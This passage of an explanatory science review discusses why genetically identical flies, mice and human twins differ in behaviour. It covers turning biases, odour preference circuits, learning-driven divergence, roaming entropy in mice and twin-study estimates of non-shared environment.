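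Some flies' turning biases are too strong to be explained by luck in the maze. Over 500 turns, about 19 in 20 flies with no preference would go right between 46 and 54 per cent of the time. Yet Lall, Milton and de Bivort (2025) report in *Family-based selection* that a group of 100 flies commonly includes some that make at least 80 per cent of their turns in one direction.

*Precise Quantification of Behavioral Individuality From 80 Million Decisions Across 183,000 Flies* (2022) reports an average of 49.6 per cent right turns, based on nearly 80 million turns by 183,496 flies. Detecting this slight preference for left took a sample of that size, and the preference may differ a little between genotypes.

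A lifelong bias can still change over time. When researchers tracked 252 flies in round arenas for up to 30 days, each fly's preference for circling one way drifted over hours and days. A measurement taken in the morning therefore predicts a fly's behaviour that afternoon better than its behaviour a week later.

### Predicting which smell a fly prefers

Differences in flies' odour preferences may come from much smaller features than the number of axons in the medulla. A fly's receptor neurons detect odours and pass signals to projection neurons, which carry the information deeper into the brain. In *A neural correlate of individual odor preference in Drosophila*, Churgin, Lavrentovich and colleagues (2025) let isogenic flies choose between two odours that flies dislike, then recorded activity in one of the two kinds of neuron while each fly smelled a range of odours.

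The receptor neurons' activity explained only 3 per cent of the variation in the flies' choices. A pattern of activity in the projection neurons explained 15 per cent among the 47 flies that the researchers used to build their model, and 31 per cent among the flies they kept back to test it. A model usually does worse on new animals, so the higher figure is probably partly due to the small size of the test group. Across all 69 flies, the projection neuron pattern explained 20 per cent.

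Imprecise measurements and changes over time both weaken such a correlation. Churgin and colleagues estimated that without these effects the neural activity would explain 46 per cent of the variation, but this estimate is very uncertain, with a 90 per cent interval from 6 to 90 per cent.

The projection neurons predicted preference but the receptor neurons did not, so the researchers looked at the junctions between them. The density of Bruchpilot, a protein found where receptor neurons release their signals, explained 22 per cent of the variation in preference in a first group of 22 flies, but only 9 per cent in all 53 flies tested. The researchers also built a 3,062-neuron simulation of this part of the brain. Random variation in the junctions, but not in other parts of the circuit, reproduced the differences they had recorded between real flies.

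Smelling an odour can change how a fly's neurons respond to it later, so the recordings might have reflected what each fly had just smelled during the choice test. To check, the researchers gave new flies the same sequence of odours earlier flies had encountered, but no choice. The model could not predict from the new flies' neural activity which odours they had received. This makes experience during the test an unlikely explanation, although experiences earlier in the flies' lives could still be responsible. The evidence of a cause is also weaker than that of Linneweber and colleagues, because they altered the circuit and saw the behaviour change.

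### When the surroundings change

All these experiments tested each fly repeatedly in much the same conditions. *Individuality across environmental context in Drosophila melanogaster* (Mathejczyk, Knief and colleagues, 2026) examines whether a fly that stands out in one setting also stands out in another. The team, which includes Linneweber, tested 400 flies at 23 and 32 degrees, in light and in darkness, and in two kinds of arena, a small round chamber and a Y-maze. The table gives the correlation between the flies' scores in settings that differed in one of these conditions.

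| Behaviour | Temperature | Light or dark | Type of arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking speed | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.09 |
| Avoiding the centre | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.03 |
| Turning speed | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.09 |

Heat made most flies more active, but a fly that was slow for its group at 23 degrees was usually still slow for its group at 32. In a different arena, a fly's earlier walking speed barely predicted how fast it would walk. The exception was the share of time a fly spent walking, which persisted in the new arena and had modest correlations of 0.26 to 0.40 for all three changes.

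Part of the loss may come from the measures. A fly in a narrow corridor is always close to a wall, so avoiding the centre can hardly mean the same thing in a Y-maze as in a round chamber. That objection doesn't apply to another of their comparisons, between two versions of the two-stripe test. The stripes were the same size and colour in both, but the newer arena displayed them on LED panels. The flies' average behaviour was similar in the two arenas, but an individual's attention to the stripes in one did not predict its attention in the other. Individuals were consistent across the two arenas only in measures of general activity.

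Lopsided DCNs predict a narrow path in the arena where Linneweber and colleagues tested their flies, but they might predict much less in a different arena. Some differences do persist across even larger changes in setting. Mathejczyk and colleagues also glued flies to a pin in front of LED stripes so that they could fly on the spot, and found that a fly's attention to the stripes was consistent between walking and flying. A fly's bias in a Y-maze also correlates with the direction in which it circles an open arena.

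Changes in the group average were a poor guide to whether individual flies kept their order. Temperature changed the average a lot but left the order much the same, while switching to the LED arena barely changed the average but substantially changed the order.

### Bet-hedging or unavoidable noise

Bet-hedging, which Sweep and colleagues suggested for clonal fish, may explain why evolution leaves a fly's wiring to chance. To see how varied offspring can be an advantage, suppose that wet and dry years are equally common, that active flies leave 3 surviving young each in a wet year and 0.2 in a dry year, and that inactive flies do the reverse.

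A genotype that produces only active flies averages 1.6 young per fly. But growth rates multiply from year to year, so after one wet and one dry year it has 3 × 0.2, or 0.6, times as many flies as before, and it will eventually die out. A genotype whose young are half active and half inactive has the same average but gets 1.6 every year, so over the same two years it grows by a factor of 1.6 × 1.6, or 2.56.

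The rival view is that varied behaviour is a drawback animals can't avoid, because they grow out of molecules that behave randomly. Lall and colleagues, who describe both views, cite research in which 23 per cent of genes differed in activity among genetically identical flies from essentially the same conditions.

Bet-hedging could evolve only if genes affect how much offspring vary, as they do in flies. The Molecular Ecologist's *Behavioral individuality reveals genetic control of phenotypic variability* (2015) describes how Julien Ayroles, Benjamin de Bivort and colleagues measured turning in thousands of flies from 159 inbred lines. The amount of variation was heritable, but the direction of a fly's bias is not. In some lines, most flies turn left and right about equally, while other lines produce many strong left-turners and many strong right-turners.

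Selection could increase this variation quickly. When Lall and colleagues simulated breeding from the most varied families, the population made three quarters of its eventual gain in variability within about six generations. But they had built heritable variability into the simulation, so the result doesn't show whether natural selection has ever favoured varied flies. Heritable variability is also compatible with the noise view, since some genotypes may just be worse at limiting random variation in development.

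An experiment with predators is ambiguous in the same way. *Development under predation risk increases serotonin-signaling, variability of turning behavior and survival* reports that male flies reared with spiders varied more in their turning bias than flies reared without them (0.11 against 0.08 on the study's measure of spread). The paper also links rearing with spiders to better survival. A supporter of bet-hedging could say that the flies spread their risks when life became dangerous, but stress may instead have made their development less precise, and they could have survived better for some other reason, such as being more alert.

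The Notch system is evidence against the strictest version of the noise view. In other tissues, the same kind of signalling ensures that one of two sister cells becomes type A and the other type B, though nobody can predict which will be which. Random events in cells therefore don't have to produce varied animals, and evolution could presumably have made DCN wiring more uniform if the variation did serious harm.

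*Mutual inhibition among postmitotic neurons regulates robustness of brain wiring in Drosophila* argues that rigidly assigned targets would leave a developing brain less able to cope with unpredictable numbers of cells. Since the number of DCNs varies threefold, a flexible way of allocating axons may be worth having for that reason alone, and the differences in behaviour may be only a side effect. The paper also suggests that individual variation could help a species adapt to a changing environment, which is compatible with the first benefit.

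The evidence for bet-hedging is stronger in microbes and plants than in animal behaviour, where *Precise Quantification of Behavioral Individuality From 80 Million Decisions Across 183,000 Flies* describes it as limited. A convincing test in flies would compare genotypes that produce varied behaviour with genotypes that produce uniform behaviour, and measure which left more descendants in fluctuating conditions. Turning bias may be a poor trait for such a test, because it is hard to think of conditions that would favour flies that turn left.

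## How learning and experience widen differences between identical animals

The wiring that guides a fly between two stripes no longer changes once the fly is an adult. Other differences between identical animals may start later, with a small accident whose effects build on one another. WHCP (2025), a radio station, gives the example of two genetically identical male mice that fight over food. One happens to win, eats more and grows bigger than its twin, so it is more likely to win their next fight.

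An accident changes what an animal does, which changes what it encounters next, which changes its body or what it learns, and so changes what it does after that. Biologists call this a feedback loop. Suppose one mouse is a gram heavier than another, and its extra meals widen the gap by 5 per cent a week. After 20 weeks the gap is 2.7 grams. A feedback loop can also shrink a difference. If the lighter mouse is hungrier, searches harder for food and narrows the one-gram gap by 5 per cent a week, the gap is about a third of a gram after 20 weeks.

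*Competitive social feedback amplifies the role of early life contingency* (Zipple, Kuo and colleagues, 2025) reports on a study of free-living mice that were genetically almost identical. The males, which compete for territory, soon split into those with access to resources and those without. The females, which don't compete in this way, stayed much more alike.

### Flies that could learn and flies that could not

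In Zipple's males, the loop involves territory and food. In *Learning is a fundamental source of individuality*, Manna, Brea and colleagues (2026) tested whether learning alone can start such a loop. They ran 64 flies at once, each in its own Y-shaped maze, so that a vibration or a change in temperature would reach every fly at the same time. A screen under the mazes lit one arm of each maze green and the other two blue.

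After three minutes of free exploration, the flies began a 20-minute task. For half of them, the green arm now gave a mild electric shock, which stopped when the fly moved to a blue arm. For the other half, the green arm stayed harmless, so they had nothing to learn.

The researchers tested 64 flies from each of 88 wild-type (non-mutant) inbred lines. After excluding flies that barely explored, they analysed the remaining 5,239, which together had made about half a million choices between arms. The unshocked flies spent 29.9 per cent of their time in the green arm and the shocked flies 23.3 per cent. Mutant flies with poor memories can feel the shock but hardly avoided the green arm, so the other flies had probably learned to avoid it.

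The shocked flies' scores were also more spread out. The scores of unshocked flies of one genotype usually formed a bell curve, but those of shocked flies often did not. Variance may not reflect this difference, because scores with one central peak can have the same variance as scores in two clusters. Manna and colleagues therefore devised a measure of the distribution's shape, which they call residual individuality. They rescaled each group's scores to a common range, sorted the flies into ten bins by score and calculated how evenly the flies filled them. The shapes differed more between genotypes when the flies could learn.

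Part of the change in shape may arise because a fly's time in the green arm can't fall below zero. When a whole genotype learns to avoid green, its scores pile up near zero and stop forming a bell curve, even if the flies have not become more different from one another. The groups were also small for this kind of analysis, with about 30 flies of each genotype in each condition, or about three per bin. In the journal's public reviews of *Learning is a fundamental source of individuality*, one reviewer found the statistical argument hard to follow and its strength hard to judge, but later accepted that the revised version had dealt with the main points.

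### The arm a fly started in

The comparison between starting arms is easier to interpret. The task began at the same moment for every fly, wherever it was. A fly in the green arm got a shock within the first second, while a fly in a blue arm got no shock until it walked into the green one. After that, the same rules applied to both.

The starting arm affected the unshocked flies' first scores, but the effect soon disappeared. In flies that could learn, it lasted through many later choices. Manna and colleagues tracked it over the first 50 choices, which is most of a session for a shocked fly (the average was 63). They compare it to the butterfly effect. The starting arm had the largest effect on flies that had preferred green beforehand and then learned well.

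This result calls for caution for two reasons. The researchers did not assign the starting arms at random, and a fly that likes green is more likely to start on green. They partly dealt with this by grouping the flies by their earlier colour preference. They also grouped the flies by how well they learned, but they calculated the learning scores from the same session. A fly that starts in the green arm and later avoids it will almost automatically count as a good learner, which could exaggerate the effect among good learners.

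Flies might also differ after shocks because some are more sensitive than others, but learning seems the better explanation. Manna and colleagues found no correlation between how strongly a fly reacted to the shock and how well it avoided green. The forgetful mutants, which received shocks but learned little, also varied less than normal flies. The researchers acknowledge that neither result rules out a more complicated effect of sensitivity.

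### Leaving out one cause at a time

Manna and colleagues simulated the flies on a computer to compare the sizes of the causes. Each simulated fly stayed in an arm for a random time and then turned in a random direction. A learning rule could change the fly's tendencies after each shock. In the full simulation, flies of the same genotype started with somewhat different tendencies, and the averages and spread depended on genotype. The other three simulations each removed one of these features.

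| Simulation | What it left out | Fit to the real flies |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Nothing | Best |
| No learning | Any lasting effect of a shock | Second |
| No genetics | Differences between genotypes | Third |
| No prior individuality | Differences between flies of one genotype at the start | Worst |

The simulation without prior individuality failed most obviously to reproduce how the number of choices varied among real flies. Leaving out learning reduced the simulation's accuracy the least. Learning during the task therefore had a much smaller effect than whatever had happened to the flies before it, and for some genotypes it seemed to have no effect. This is unsurprising, since the flies had only 20 minutes to learn and were already five days into adult life. But without learning, the simulation could not reproduce how behaviour changed during the session, or the distribution of scores,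 which departed from a bell curve.

Manna and colleagues attribute the differences at the start of the task to life experience, which for them includes chance events in development. The simulation can't separate these chance events from other experience, because it draws the starting differences at random and would work just as well if they came entirely from noise in brain development.

The full simulation fitted better, after a penalty for complexity, when all flies of a genotype learned at the same rate. The simulated flies of a genotype therefore diverged because they started with different tendencies and had different experiences, not because some learned faster than others.

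### What genotype determines

Manna and colleagues conclude that genetics "merely bounds" behaviour. A fly's genotype sets the range of things it might do, and its history largely determines where in that range it ends up. The researchers trained a neural network to identify a fly's genotype from the record of its session, and the network was right 3.4 per cent of the time, compared with 1.1 per cent for guessing. The ranges overlapped so much that nearly any behaviour could come from nearly any genotype.

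These ranges overlap so much that "bounds" may be too strong a word. Genotype clearly affected the averages, as flies of some lines learned nothing while flies of others spent less than a tenth of their time in the shocked arm. Someone who knew a fly's genotype could predict the average behaviour of thirty such flies fairly well, but could predict that one fly's behaviour only poorly.

We also don't know how long the effects of learning last. The main experiment tested each fly once, and the second public reviewer suggested following individuals for longer. A smaller experiment retested 507 flies over several days, but it used only two genotypes, one of them a poor-memory mutant, and changed the task from day to day. Manna and colleagues acknowledge that flies might become more alike again once they have all finished learning, and that genotype might then predict behaviour better. The effect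 of the starting arm is a plausible origin for individuality, but it can't be counted as individuality until someone shows that the differences last.

### Forty mice in one enclosure

Experiments on mice have lasted much longer. In 2013 Gerd Kempermann and colleagues published a study of 40 inbred female mice that had lived together for three months, starting in adolescence. Their enclosure had several levels joined by tubes, and 20 antennas tracked a transponder under each mouse's skin. Science in the Classroom's *New neurons stand out from the crowd* reprints the study with notes for students.

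The researchers measured how evenly each mouse covered the enclosure, which they called roaming entropy. In later papers they scaled it to run from 0 to 1:

RE = −Σ p log p / log k

Here p is the share of time a mouse spends near a given antenna, k is the number of antennas, and the sum runs over all of them. With 20 antennas, a mouse scores 0 if it never leaves one of them, 0.23 if it divides its time equally between two, and 1 if it divides its time equally among all 20. A mouse can run a lot within a small area and still have a low score.

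The team divided the three months into four periods and kept a running total of each mouse's scores. The variance between mice in this total was 22 times as large at the end as after the first period, but most of that increase could come from the adding up. If each mouse had kept roaming exactly as it did in the first period, its total would have quadrupled and the variance would have grown 16-fold (four squared) without any divergence. Since 22 is more than 16, the mice did grow apart, but probably by much less than the 22-fold increase suggests.

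A later experiment from the same group avoids this problem by using the scores for each period separately. *Individual behavioral trajectories shape whole-brain connectivity in mice* describes 38 females tracked for 12 weeks in a rack of connected cages. Variance between individuals again increased. Some mice kept roaming widely, while others settled into a smaller part of the rack.

Early roaming in the 2013 experiment predicted later roaming poorly. Mice that roamed more in the first period did not clearly increase their roaming faster than the others, though a simple feedback loop should widen any initial gaps. With only 40 mice, the experiment could have missed a moderate relationship. The loop might also have amplified chance events that happened later, or differences that did not show up in roaming.

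The mice may also have differed before they arrived, because the researchers took them from as many litters as possible and the mothers' care may have varied. In *Natural variations in maternal behavior shape anxiety and hippocampal neurogenesis in offspring*, pups with less attentive mothers differed more from one another, perhaps because they left the nest more often and so had more varied experiences.

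The 2013 experiment also did not show that the rich surroundings caused the divergence. The comparison mice lived in small cages with one antenna each, where their roaming could not be measured in the same way, so they might have diverged as well. Körholz, Zocher and colleagues (2018), in *Selective increases in inter-individual variability in response to environmental enrichment*, compared 40 mice in an enriched enclosure with 40 in standard cages on many other traits. The enriched mice varied more in some traits but not in others.

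### Social rank

In a shared enclosure, a low-ranking mouse may keep to one corner because other mice drive it out of the rest. Differences in roaming would then reflect rank more than anything the mouse had learned by exploring.

The 2013 team ran a second enclosure of 40 mice at the same time and watched how the animals behaved. *Association between exploratory activity and social individuality in genetically identical mice* (Freund, Brandmaier and colleagues, 2015) reports no fights or bites among the 24 mice observed in each of three rounds. In the second round, the mice that roamed most widely approached and sniffed others less (a correlation of −0.49), which the researchers took as a sign that individualisation "has a social component". But the correlation was 0.39 in the first round and −0.11 in the third, so the evidence for a stable link is weak.

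A different group built an enclosure called Souris City and reported in *Social interactions impact on the dopaminergic system and drive individuality* that identical mice living there gradually diverged in where they spent their time and how long they spent alone. That paper gives social life a much larger role in creating such differences.

Rank has been a poor predictor of how mice explore. *Phenotypic variability between Social Dominance Ranks in laboratory mice* found large individual differences that neither rank nor cage systematically explained, although many mice changed rank during the three-week study, which would weaken any relationship. In *Social dominance hierarchy type and rank contribute to phenotypic variation within cages*, subordinate mice explored more than dominant ones in some tests but not in others. If dominant mice were restricting their movement, one would expect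 subordinates to explore less. A meta-analysis cited in *Social context as a source of variability in the psychological sciences* found no clear effect of rank.

Even if rank did predict roaming, rank could itself result from individual differences, as *Individual differences drive social hierarchies in male mouse societies* proposes, or be one step in the feedback loop. A mouse that loses a fight by bad luck, drops in rank and then avoids the feeding area has become different through experience. The objection therefore weakens the claim that exploring and learning make mice different more than it weakens the broader claim that experience does. In the clonal mollies, growing up with other fish made no detectable difference to individuality.

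### New neurons

The 2013 study's other main result was that mice that had roamed more widely by the end had more new neurons in the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory and navigation. Mice continue to grow neurons there as adults. The correlation was 0.46, which accounts for about a fifth of the variation. The number of times a mouse passed an antenna had no clear link with new neurons.

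Exploring might have stimulated the growth of new neurons, or the new neurons might have made the mice explore. If both are true, they would form a loop inside the brain. Bogado Lopes, Małz and colleagues tested the second possibility in *Loss of individualized behavioral trajectories in adult neurogenesis-deficient cyclin D2 knockout mice* (2023). They used mice that lack the cyclin D2 gene and grow hardly any new neurons as adults, and kept 40 of them with 40 normal mice in a single large enclosure for three months.

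The normal mice developed lasting differences in roaming, which grew over time, while the mice without the gene continued to resemble one another. The mice without the gene also moved more randomly at first and settled down less. Because all 80 mice shared one enclosure, a difference in surroundings can't explain the result. But the mice without the gene had lacked it since conception, which may have affected their behaviour in other ways too. They also weighed less and had slightly higher blood sugar. Among the normal mice, roaming accounted for only 10 per cent of the variation in new neurons, half the share in the original experiment.

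### Mice that set their own pace

Barde, Renner and colleagues (2025) looked at learning more directly in *Beyond nature, nurture, and chance*. Sixteen genetically identical female mice lived in a cage with a drinking station in each corner. A mouse could get sweetened water by poking its nose into a correct corner, and could try as often as it liked during the hours when the water was available. The rules became harder over about two months. At first three corners were correct, then only one. Next, the correct corner moved around the cage, and finally the mice had to shuttle between opposite corners.

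The mice came to differ more in how often they chose correctly. Repeatability rose because the variance among individuals grew while the variance within individuals stayed about the same.

Barde and colleagues attribute the divergence to the mice's own choices, which they call individual agency, and support this with a simulation. They gave 16 simulated mice different starting scores and compared three ways the scores might change. In two, the scores changed only through random noise. In the third, which they call reinforcement, each mouse's score also rose or fell by a fixed amount per trial. The mice diverged most under reinforcement.

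That result follows almost directly from the simulation's setup. Each simulated mouse had its own rate of improvement, drawn at random before the first trial and unaffected by anything that happened to it later, so the mice were bound to spread out. The simulation shows that the real mice probably improved at different rates, but a mouse could have improved faster because it was born with a slightly better brain for the task or because it had made better choices.

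In some tasks the real mice's learning curves converged, which tended to happen when the mice were doing badly. Mice in an experiment by the International Brain Laboratory, a collaboration between many research groups, differed during training but became more alike by the end. Barde and colleagues suspect that those mice had reached the standard the test required and had no room left to differ. In Barde and colleagues' own cage, the mice diverged again whenever a new task began.

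## What identical twins show

Identical twins are the nearest human equivalent to clones. Researchers have followed some twins for decades, whereas studies of mice in shared enclosures lasted about three months. Because identical twins usually grow up in the same home, they might resemble each other through their genes, their upbringing or both. Researchers try to separate these influences by comparing them with fraternal twins, who also share a home but come from two eggs and are no more closely related than other siblings.

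### The twin method

The method divides the variation in a trait into three parts that add up to 1:

- A is the genetic part.
- C is the shared (or common) environment, meaning anything apart from genes that makes twins who grow up together more alike.
- E is the non-shared environment, meaning everything that makes identical twins differ.

Identical twins have all their genes in common, and fraternal twins have on average half of the genes that vary between people. If both kinds of twin also share their surroundings to the same extent, the correlations within pairs should be:

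r_MZ = A + C (identical twins)

r_DZ = A/2 + C (fraternal twins)

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves half of A, so A = 2(r_MZ − r_DZ). C is the rest of the identical twins' correlation, r_MZ − A, and E is 1 − r_MZ.

Suppose identical twins correlate 0.5 on a questionnaire about anxiety and fraternal twins correlate 0.25. A is 2 × (0.5 − 0.25), or 0.5. C is 0.5 − 0.5, or 0, so growing up in the same family has not made the twins any more alike. E is also 0.5, which means half the variation remains between people with the same genes and parents.

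"Environment" is a misleading name for this half. As *Genetics of biologically based psychological differences* points out, it includes mutations, chance epigenetic changes and measurement error. If one twin misreads a question or fills in the form on a bad day, her score moves away from her sister's, and the method counts the gap as non-shared environment. If everyone retakes the questionnaire a month later and repeatability (R) is 0.8, a fifth of the variation is within individuals, and all of that is counted in E.

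| Source of variation | Share of scores on one day | Share of lasting differences |
|---|---|---|
| Genes | 50% | 62.5% |
| Shared environment | 0% | 0% |
| Lasting non-shared effects | 30% | 37.5% |
| Passing moods and errors | 20% | – |

We can compare these imaginary twins with the clonal fish by removing the genetic variation, which clones don't have. That leaves 50 points, 30 of which are lasting differences, so the twins would have an R of 0.6. This calculation requires testing each twin more than once.

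The most disputed assumption is that both kinds of twin have equally similar surroundings. *A Critical Assessment of the Equal-Environment Assumption of the Twin Method* reports that identical twins' experiences of bullying correlated 0.67, against 0.39 for fraternal twins, with smaller gaps for abuse and stressful events. If such experiences make identical twins more alike, the method exaggerates A by twice the extra resemblance, because the formula doubles the difference between the two twin correlations. But identical twins may be bullied to a similar degree because they look and act alike, in which case the resemblance still starts with their genes. The dispute matters less for individuality, because E is 1 − r_MZ and does not depend on fraternal twins.

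### Results across many traits

*Fifty Years of Twin Studies* (Polderman, Benyamin and colleagues, 2015) combined virtually all the twin studies published between 1958 and 2012, covering 17,804 traits in 2,748 publications. The total was 14.6 million twin pairs, or about 2.2 million after correcting for studies that reported several traits for the same twins. On average, genetic differences accounted for 49 per cent of the variation in a trait (its heritability), and the shared environment accounted for 17 per cent.

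The correlations give slightly different estimates. They averaged 0.64 for identical twins and 0.34 for fraternal twins, which gives an A of 0.60 and a C of only 0.04. Polderman and colleagues attribute the mismatch to how individual studies choose their statistical models. Researchers usually include shared environment only when their data point to a positive value, so the average includes chance errors in that direction but not in the other. By both estimates, about a third of the variation is non-shared.

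That average covers traits from eyesight to religious belief, mostly in rich countries. A third of the studies used American twins, while African and South American twins together made up less than 1 per cent. The average also varies between datasets. For diseases, *Mapping the heritability of disease*, which used Danish national data, found an average heritability of 0.445, compared with 0.593 in Polderman and colleagues' database.

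Personality is closer to what biologists measure in fish and flies. Schwaba, Nivard and colleagues (2025), in *Personality Genomics*, attribute roughly 30 to 60 per cent of the variation in personality to genes and 40 to 70 per cent to non-shared influences, with typically no effect of shared environment. Bratko, Butković and Vukasović Hlupić (2017), in *Heritability of Personality*, list 35 samples of twins who grew up together. Weighting those samples by size, we get average correlations of about 0.47 for about 19,000 identical pairs and 0.20 for about 20,000 fraternal pairs.

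The correlation for fraternal twins is less than half that for identical twins, which additive genes and a shared home can't explain on their own. A likely reason is that some genes act in combination. Identical twins share every combination, while other relatives usually share only part of each one. *The genetics of neuroticism* gives the same explanation for why twin studies of personality find a heritability of 47 per cent and studies of families and adoptees find only 22 per cent. Clones also share every combination, so the right comparison for them is the identical twins' correlation.

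With a correlation of 0.47, one twin's score is a poor guide to the other's. Suppose a scale has an average of 50 and about two thirds of people score between 40 and 60. If one twin scores 70, the best guess for the other is 59, and 95 per cent of such twins would score between about 42 and 77. Without the first twin's score, we would guess 50 and expect a range of 30 to 70. Knowing that score moves the guess by 9 points but narrows the range by only 12 per cent.

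### Twins reared apart

Twins raised in different homes give a more direct estimate of A. If their homes had nothing in common, any resemblance between identical twins would come from their genes or from the months before they were separated.

The best-known research of this kind is the Minnesota Study of Twins Reared Apart, which began in 1979. Bouchard, Segal and Lykken (1990), in *Genetic and Environmental Influences on Special Mental Abilities*, describe 49 of its identical pairs, who were separated at about four months old on average and met again at about 30. According to *Sources of human psychological differences* (1990), the Minnesota twins were about as similar in personality, interests and social attitudes as identical twins who grew up together. The table shows the personality correlations from the three studies of separated twins that Bratko and colleagues list.

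| Where the twins came from | Identical twins reared apart | Fraternal twins reared apart |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | 0.56 (38 pairs) | – |
| Minnesota | 0.52 (44 pairs) | 0.09 (27 pairs) |
| Sweden | 0.28 (95 pairs) | 0.17 (218 pairs) |

Bratko and colleagues combine the identical twins' results into a correlation of 0.45, close to the 0.47 for twins reared together. But the largest sample has by far the lowest correlation, so the true figure could be much lower.

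The Minnesota study also attributed about 70 per cent of the variation in IQ to genes. *A Reevaluation of the 1990 Minnesota Study of Twins Reared Apart* (Joseph, 2022) rejects that conclusion. Joseph argues that the researchers made unsupported assumptions, counted as genetic most of the environmental influences they recognised, and largely overlooked cohort effects. Two people born on the same day may be alike because they grow up with the same fashions, wars and approaches to schooling. Cohort effects are a fair objection to reading the identical twins' correlation as pure heritability, but a weaker objection to the personality results as a whole, because separated fraternal twins also share a birthday but resemble each other much less.

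Identical twins raised together seem to differ in personality almost as much as those raised apart, at least in the British and Minnesota samples. Company also made little difference to the individuality of clonal mollies. Mental abilities are partly an exception. *Nurture and Nonshared Environment in Cognitive Development* (2025) found that the shared environment has a moderate effect on them while children live at home, but that this effect disappears once they live independently.

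### The search for causes

In 1987 the psychologists Robert Plomin and Denise Daniels asked why children in the same family are so different. They proposed that siblings differ because different things happen to them. Parents may treat one child more warmly, for example, or the children may have different friends and teachers. Researchers can test this by measuring such differences and checking how well they predict how differently the children turn out.

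Measured differences predicted very little. *Three Laws of Behavior Genetics and What They Mean* (Eric Turkheimer, 2000) describes his review, with Waldron, of 43 such studies. The non-shared part made up at least 50 per cent of the variation in outcomes, but the measured differences explained less than 2 per cent in the median study.

Later research has not done much better. In *Nonshared environment*, Plomin cites an analysis of 4,000 pairs of twins from preschool to adulthood. Parents' ratings of many features of the twins' surroundings predicted 0.2 per cent of the non-shared variation in the behaviour problems the twins reported at 21. Another team interviewed pairs of identical twins in which only one twin had suffered from major depression. Only one pair attributed the difference to a single event, a motorcycle accident in adolescence.

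Some of this failure may be statistical. When twins have similar experiences, the difference between them is small, so measurement error makes up more of the recorded difference. The bullying correlation was 0.67. If 80 per cent of the variation in the bullying scores is real, only about 39 per cent of the variation in the differences between twins is real, since (0.80 − 0.67) / (1 − 0.67) = 0.39. In the earlier anxiety example, that figure was 60 per cent. Multiplying the two gives 0.23, so a cause that truly explained 8 per cent of the lasting differences in anxiety would appear to explain about 2 per cent. Better measurement might therefore show the known effects to be several times larger, but it would still leave most of the non-shared part unexplained.

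### Genetic differences between twins

Jonsson and colleagues found that identical twins differ by an average of 5.2 early mutations (*Differences between germline genomes of monozygotic twins*, 2021). They also sequenced the twins' parents and children, which let them tell which mutations had arisen before the embryo split.

In about 15 per cent of twins, a substantial number of these mutations occurred in only one twin. Jonsson and colleagues found cases in which all of a twin's cells seemed to descend from a single cell of the early embryo. If that cell carried a mutation, the twin has it throughout the body, while the other twin may not have it.

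Even so, mutations have rarely explained why twins differ. *Nonshared environment* reports that studies of twin pairs in which only one twin has a psychiatric disorder, mostly using blood samples, have had limited success finding extra mutations in the affected twin. *Genome Sequencing and Transcriptome Profiling in Twins Discordant for Mayer-Rokitansky-Küster-Hauser Syndrome* studied pairs in which only one twin had a disorder of the reproductive organs. In five pairs, the researchers found just one mutation that differed between twins, although their sequencing was less sensitive than that of Jonsson and colleagues.

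Identical twins differ far more in their epigenetic marks, the chemical tags attached to DNA. *Nonshared environment* reports an average correlation between twins of only 0.14 across hundreds of thousands of sites where these tags attach. As with the clonal fish, finding these differences doesn't tell us what caused them.

### Small experiences, noise and error

A great many experiences, each with a tiny effect, could also fill the gap. Genetics offers an encouraging precedent. Early searches for personality genes tested a few likely candidates, and nearly all of their findings failed to replicate. Schwaba and colleagues describe how studies with up to 1.14 million participants have since found many reliable associations, each with a tiny effect. Together, common genetic variants account for about 10 per cent of the variation in personality.

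Experiences will be harder to find than genes. The genome is a finite list that researchers can work through, as Plomin notes, and the effects of genes mostly add up. Nobody has a list of everything that happens to a child, and the effect of one event may depend on many others. He says wearable devices and online records might capture thousands of small events, but nobody knows yet whether these data will predict anything.

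Plomin himself takes developmental noise more seriously, including the kind that leaves genetically identical flies with different wiring. He relies heavily on studies of clones. When Gärtner split mouse embryos, for example, twins that grew in the same womb were no more alike than twins that grew in different wombs, which suggests that systematic differences between wombs matter little. Plomin also cites the clonal mollies that differed on their first day of life, but Gallagher and colleagues have since weakened that evidence.

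Measurement error probably explains a good part of the measured personality differences between identical twins. Retesting can reveal the effect of a passing mood, but it misses the bias of someone who always rates himself too favourably. Ratings from another person help correct for this. In *Familial Similarity and Heritability of Personality Traits and Life Satisfaction Are Higher*, Mõttus, Kandler and colleagues collected personality ratings from 2,258 people and from an independent informant for each of them. They estimated heritability at about 40 per cent by comparing parents with their children, siblings with each other, and more distant relatives. Studies that use only self-reports typically find about 26 per cent.

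If error accounts for that whole gap, it makes up about a third of the variation in self-reports, since 26/40 is 0.65. Dividing the identical twins' correlation of 0.47 by 0.65 gives 0.72, which would cut the non-shared part from 53 per cent to 28 per cent. This suggests that error could account for about half of the non-shared part. The calculation is rough and mixes different samples, and twins may also resemble each other in how they answer questionnaires.

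Measurement error is unlikely to explain all of the differences between identical twins. Plomin cites a meta-analysis in which the non-shared effects on adults' personalities correlated about 0.50 over five years. Random errors would not correlate at all, although a lasting tendency to rate oneself too favourably would. This correlation is the closest equivalent in twin research to repeatability in clones, and it implies that about half of what separates identical twins at one time is still there five years later. Differences in depression seem less lasting. In a twin study that ran from age 28 to 38, non-shared effects accounted for 59 per cent of the change in diagnoses but only 17 per cent of the continuity.

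### The gloomy prospect

In 1987, Plomin and Daniels had considered the "gloomy prospect" that the important experiences might be "unsystematic, idiosyncratic, or serendipitous events". Studying such events would probably be a dead end, so they preferred to look for systematic causes first. Thirteen years later, after reviewing the 43 studies, Turkheimer concluded that the gloomy prospect was true.

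He argues that experience does have effects, but that they depend on what a person is already like, and that what a person is like affects which events come next. Suppose a strict teacher spurs on a twin in one family and discourages a twin in another. Averaged over many families, strictness would seem to do nothing, even though it had affected every child who had a strict teacher. The feedback loops in mice and the lasting effect of a fly's starting arm would produce much the same kind of result.

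This also means that an event both twins go through, such as their parents' divorce, can still make them less alike. Turkheimer therefore rejects other researchers' conclusion from the low values of C that families don't matter. A low C shows only that families don't make their children more alike.

Some researchers still defend systematic causes. *Differences in Parenting Behavior are Systematic Sources of the Non-shared Environment* argues that unequal treatment by parents contributes to differences in children's problem behaviour. Plomin replies that such effects are modest and disappear when one person rates the parenting and another rates the child. A mother who finds one twin difficult may report both that he behaves worse and that she is stricter with him, so ratings from the same person can correlate even if her strictness has no effect on his behaviour.

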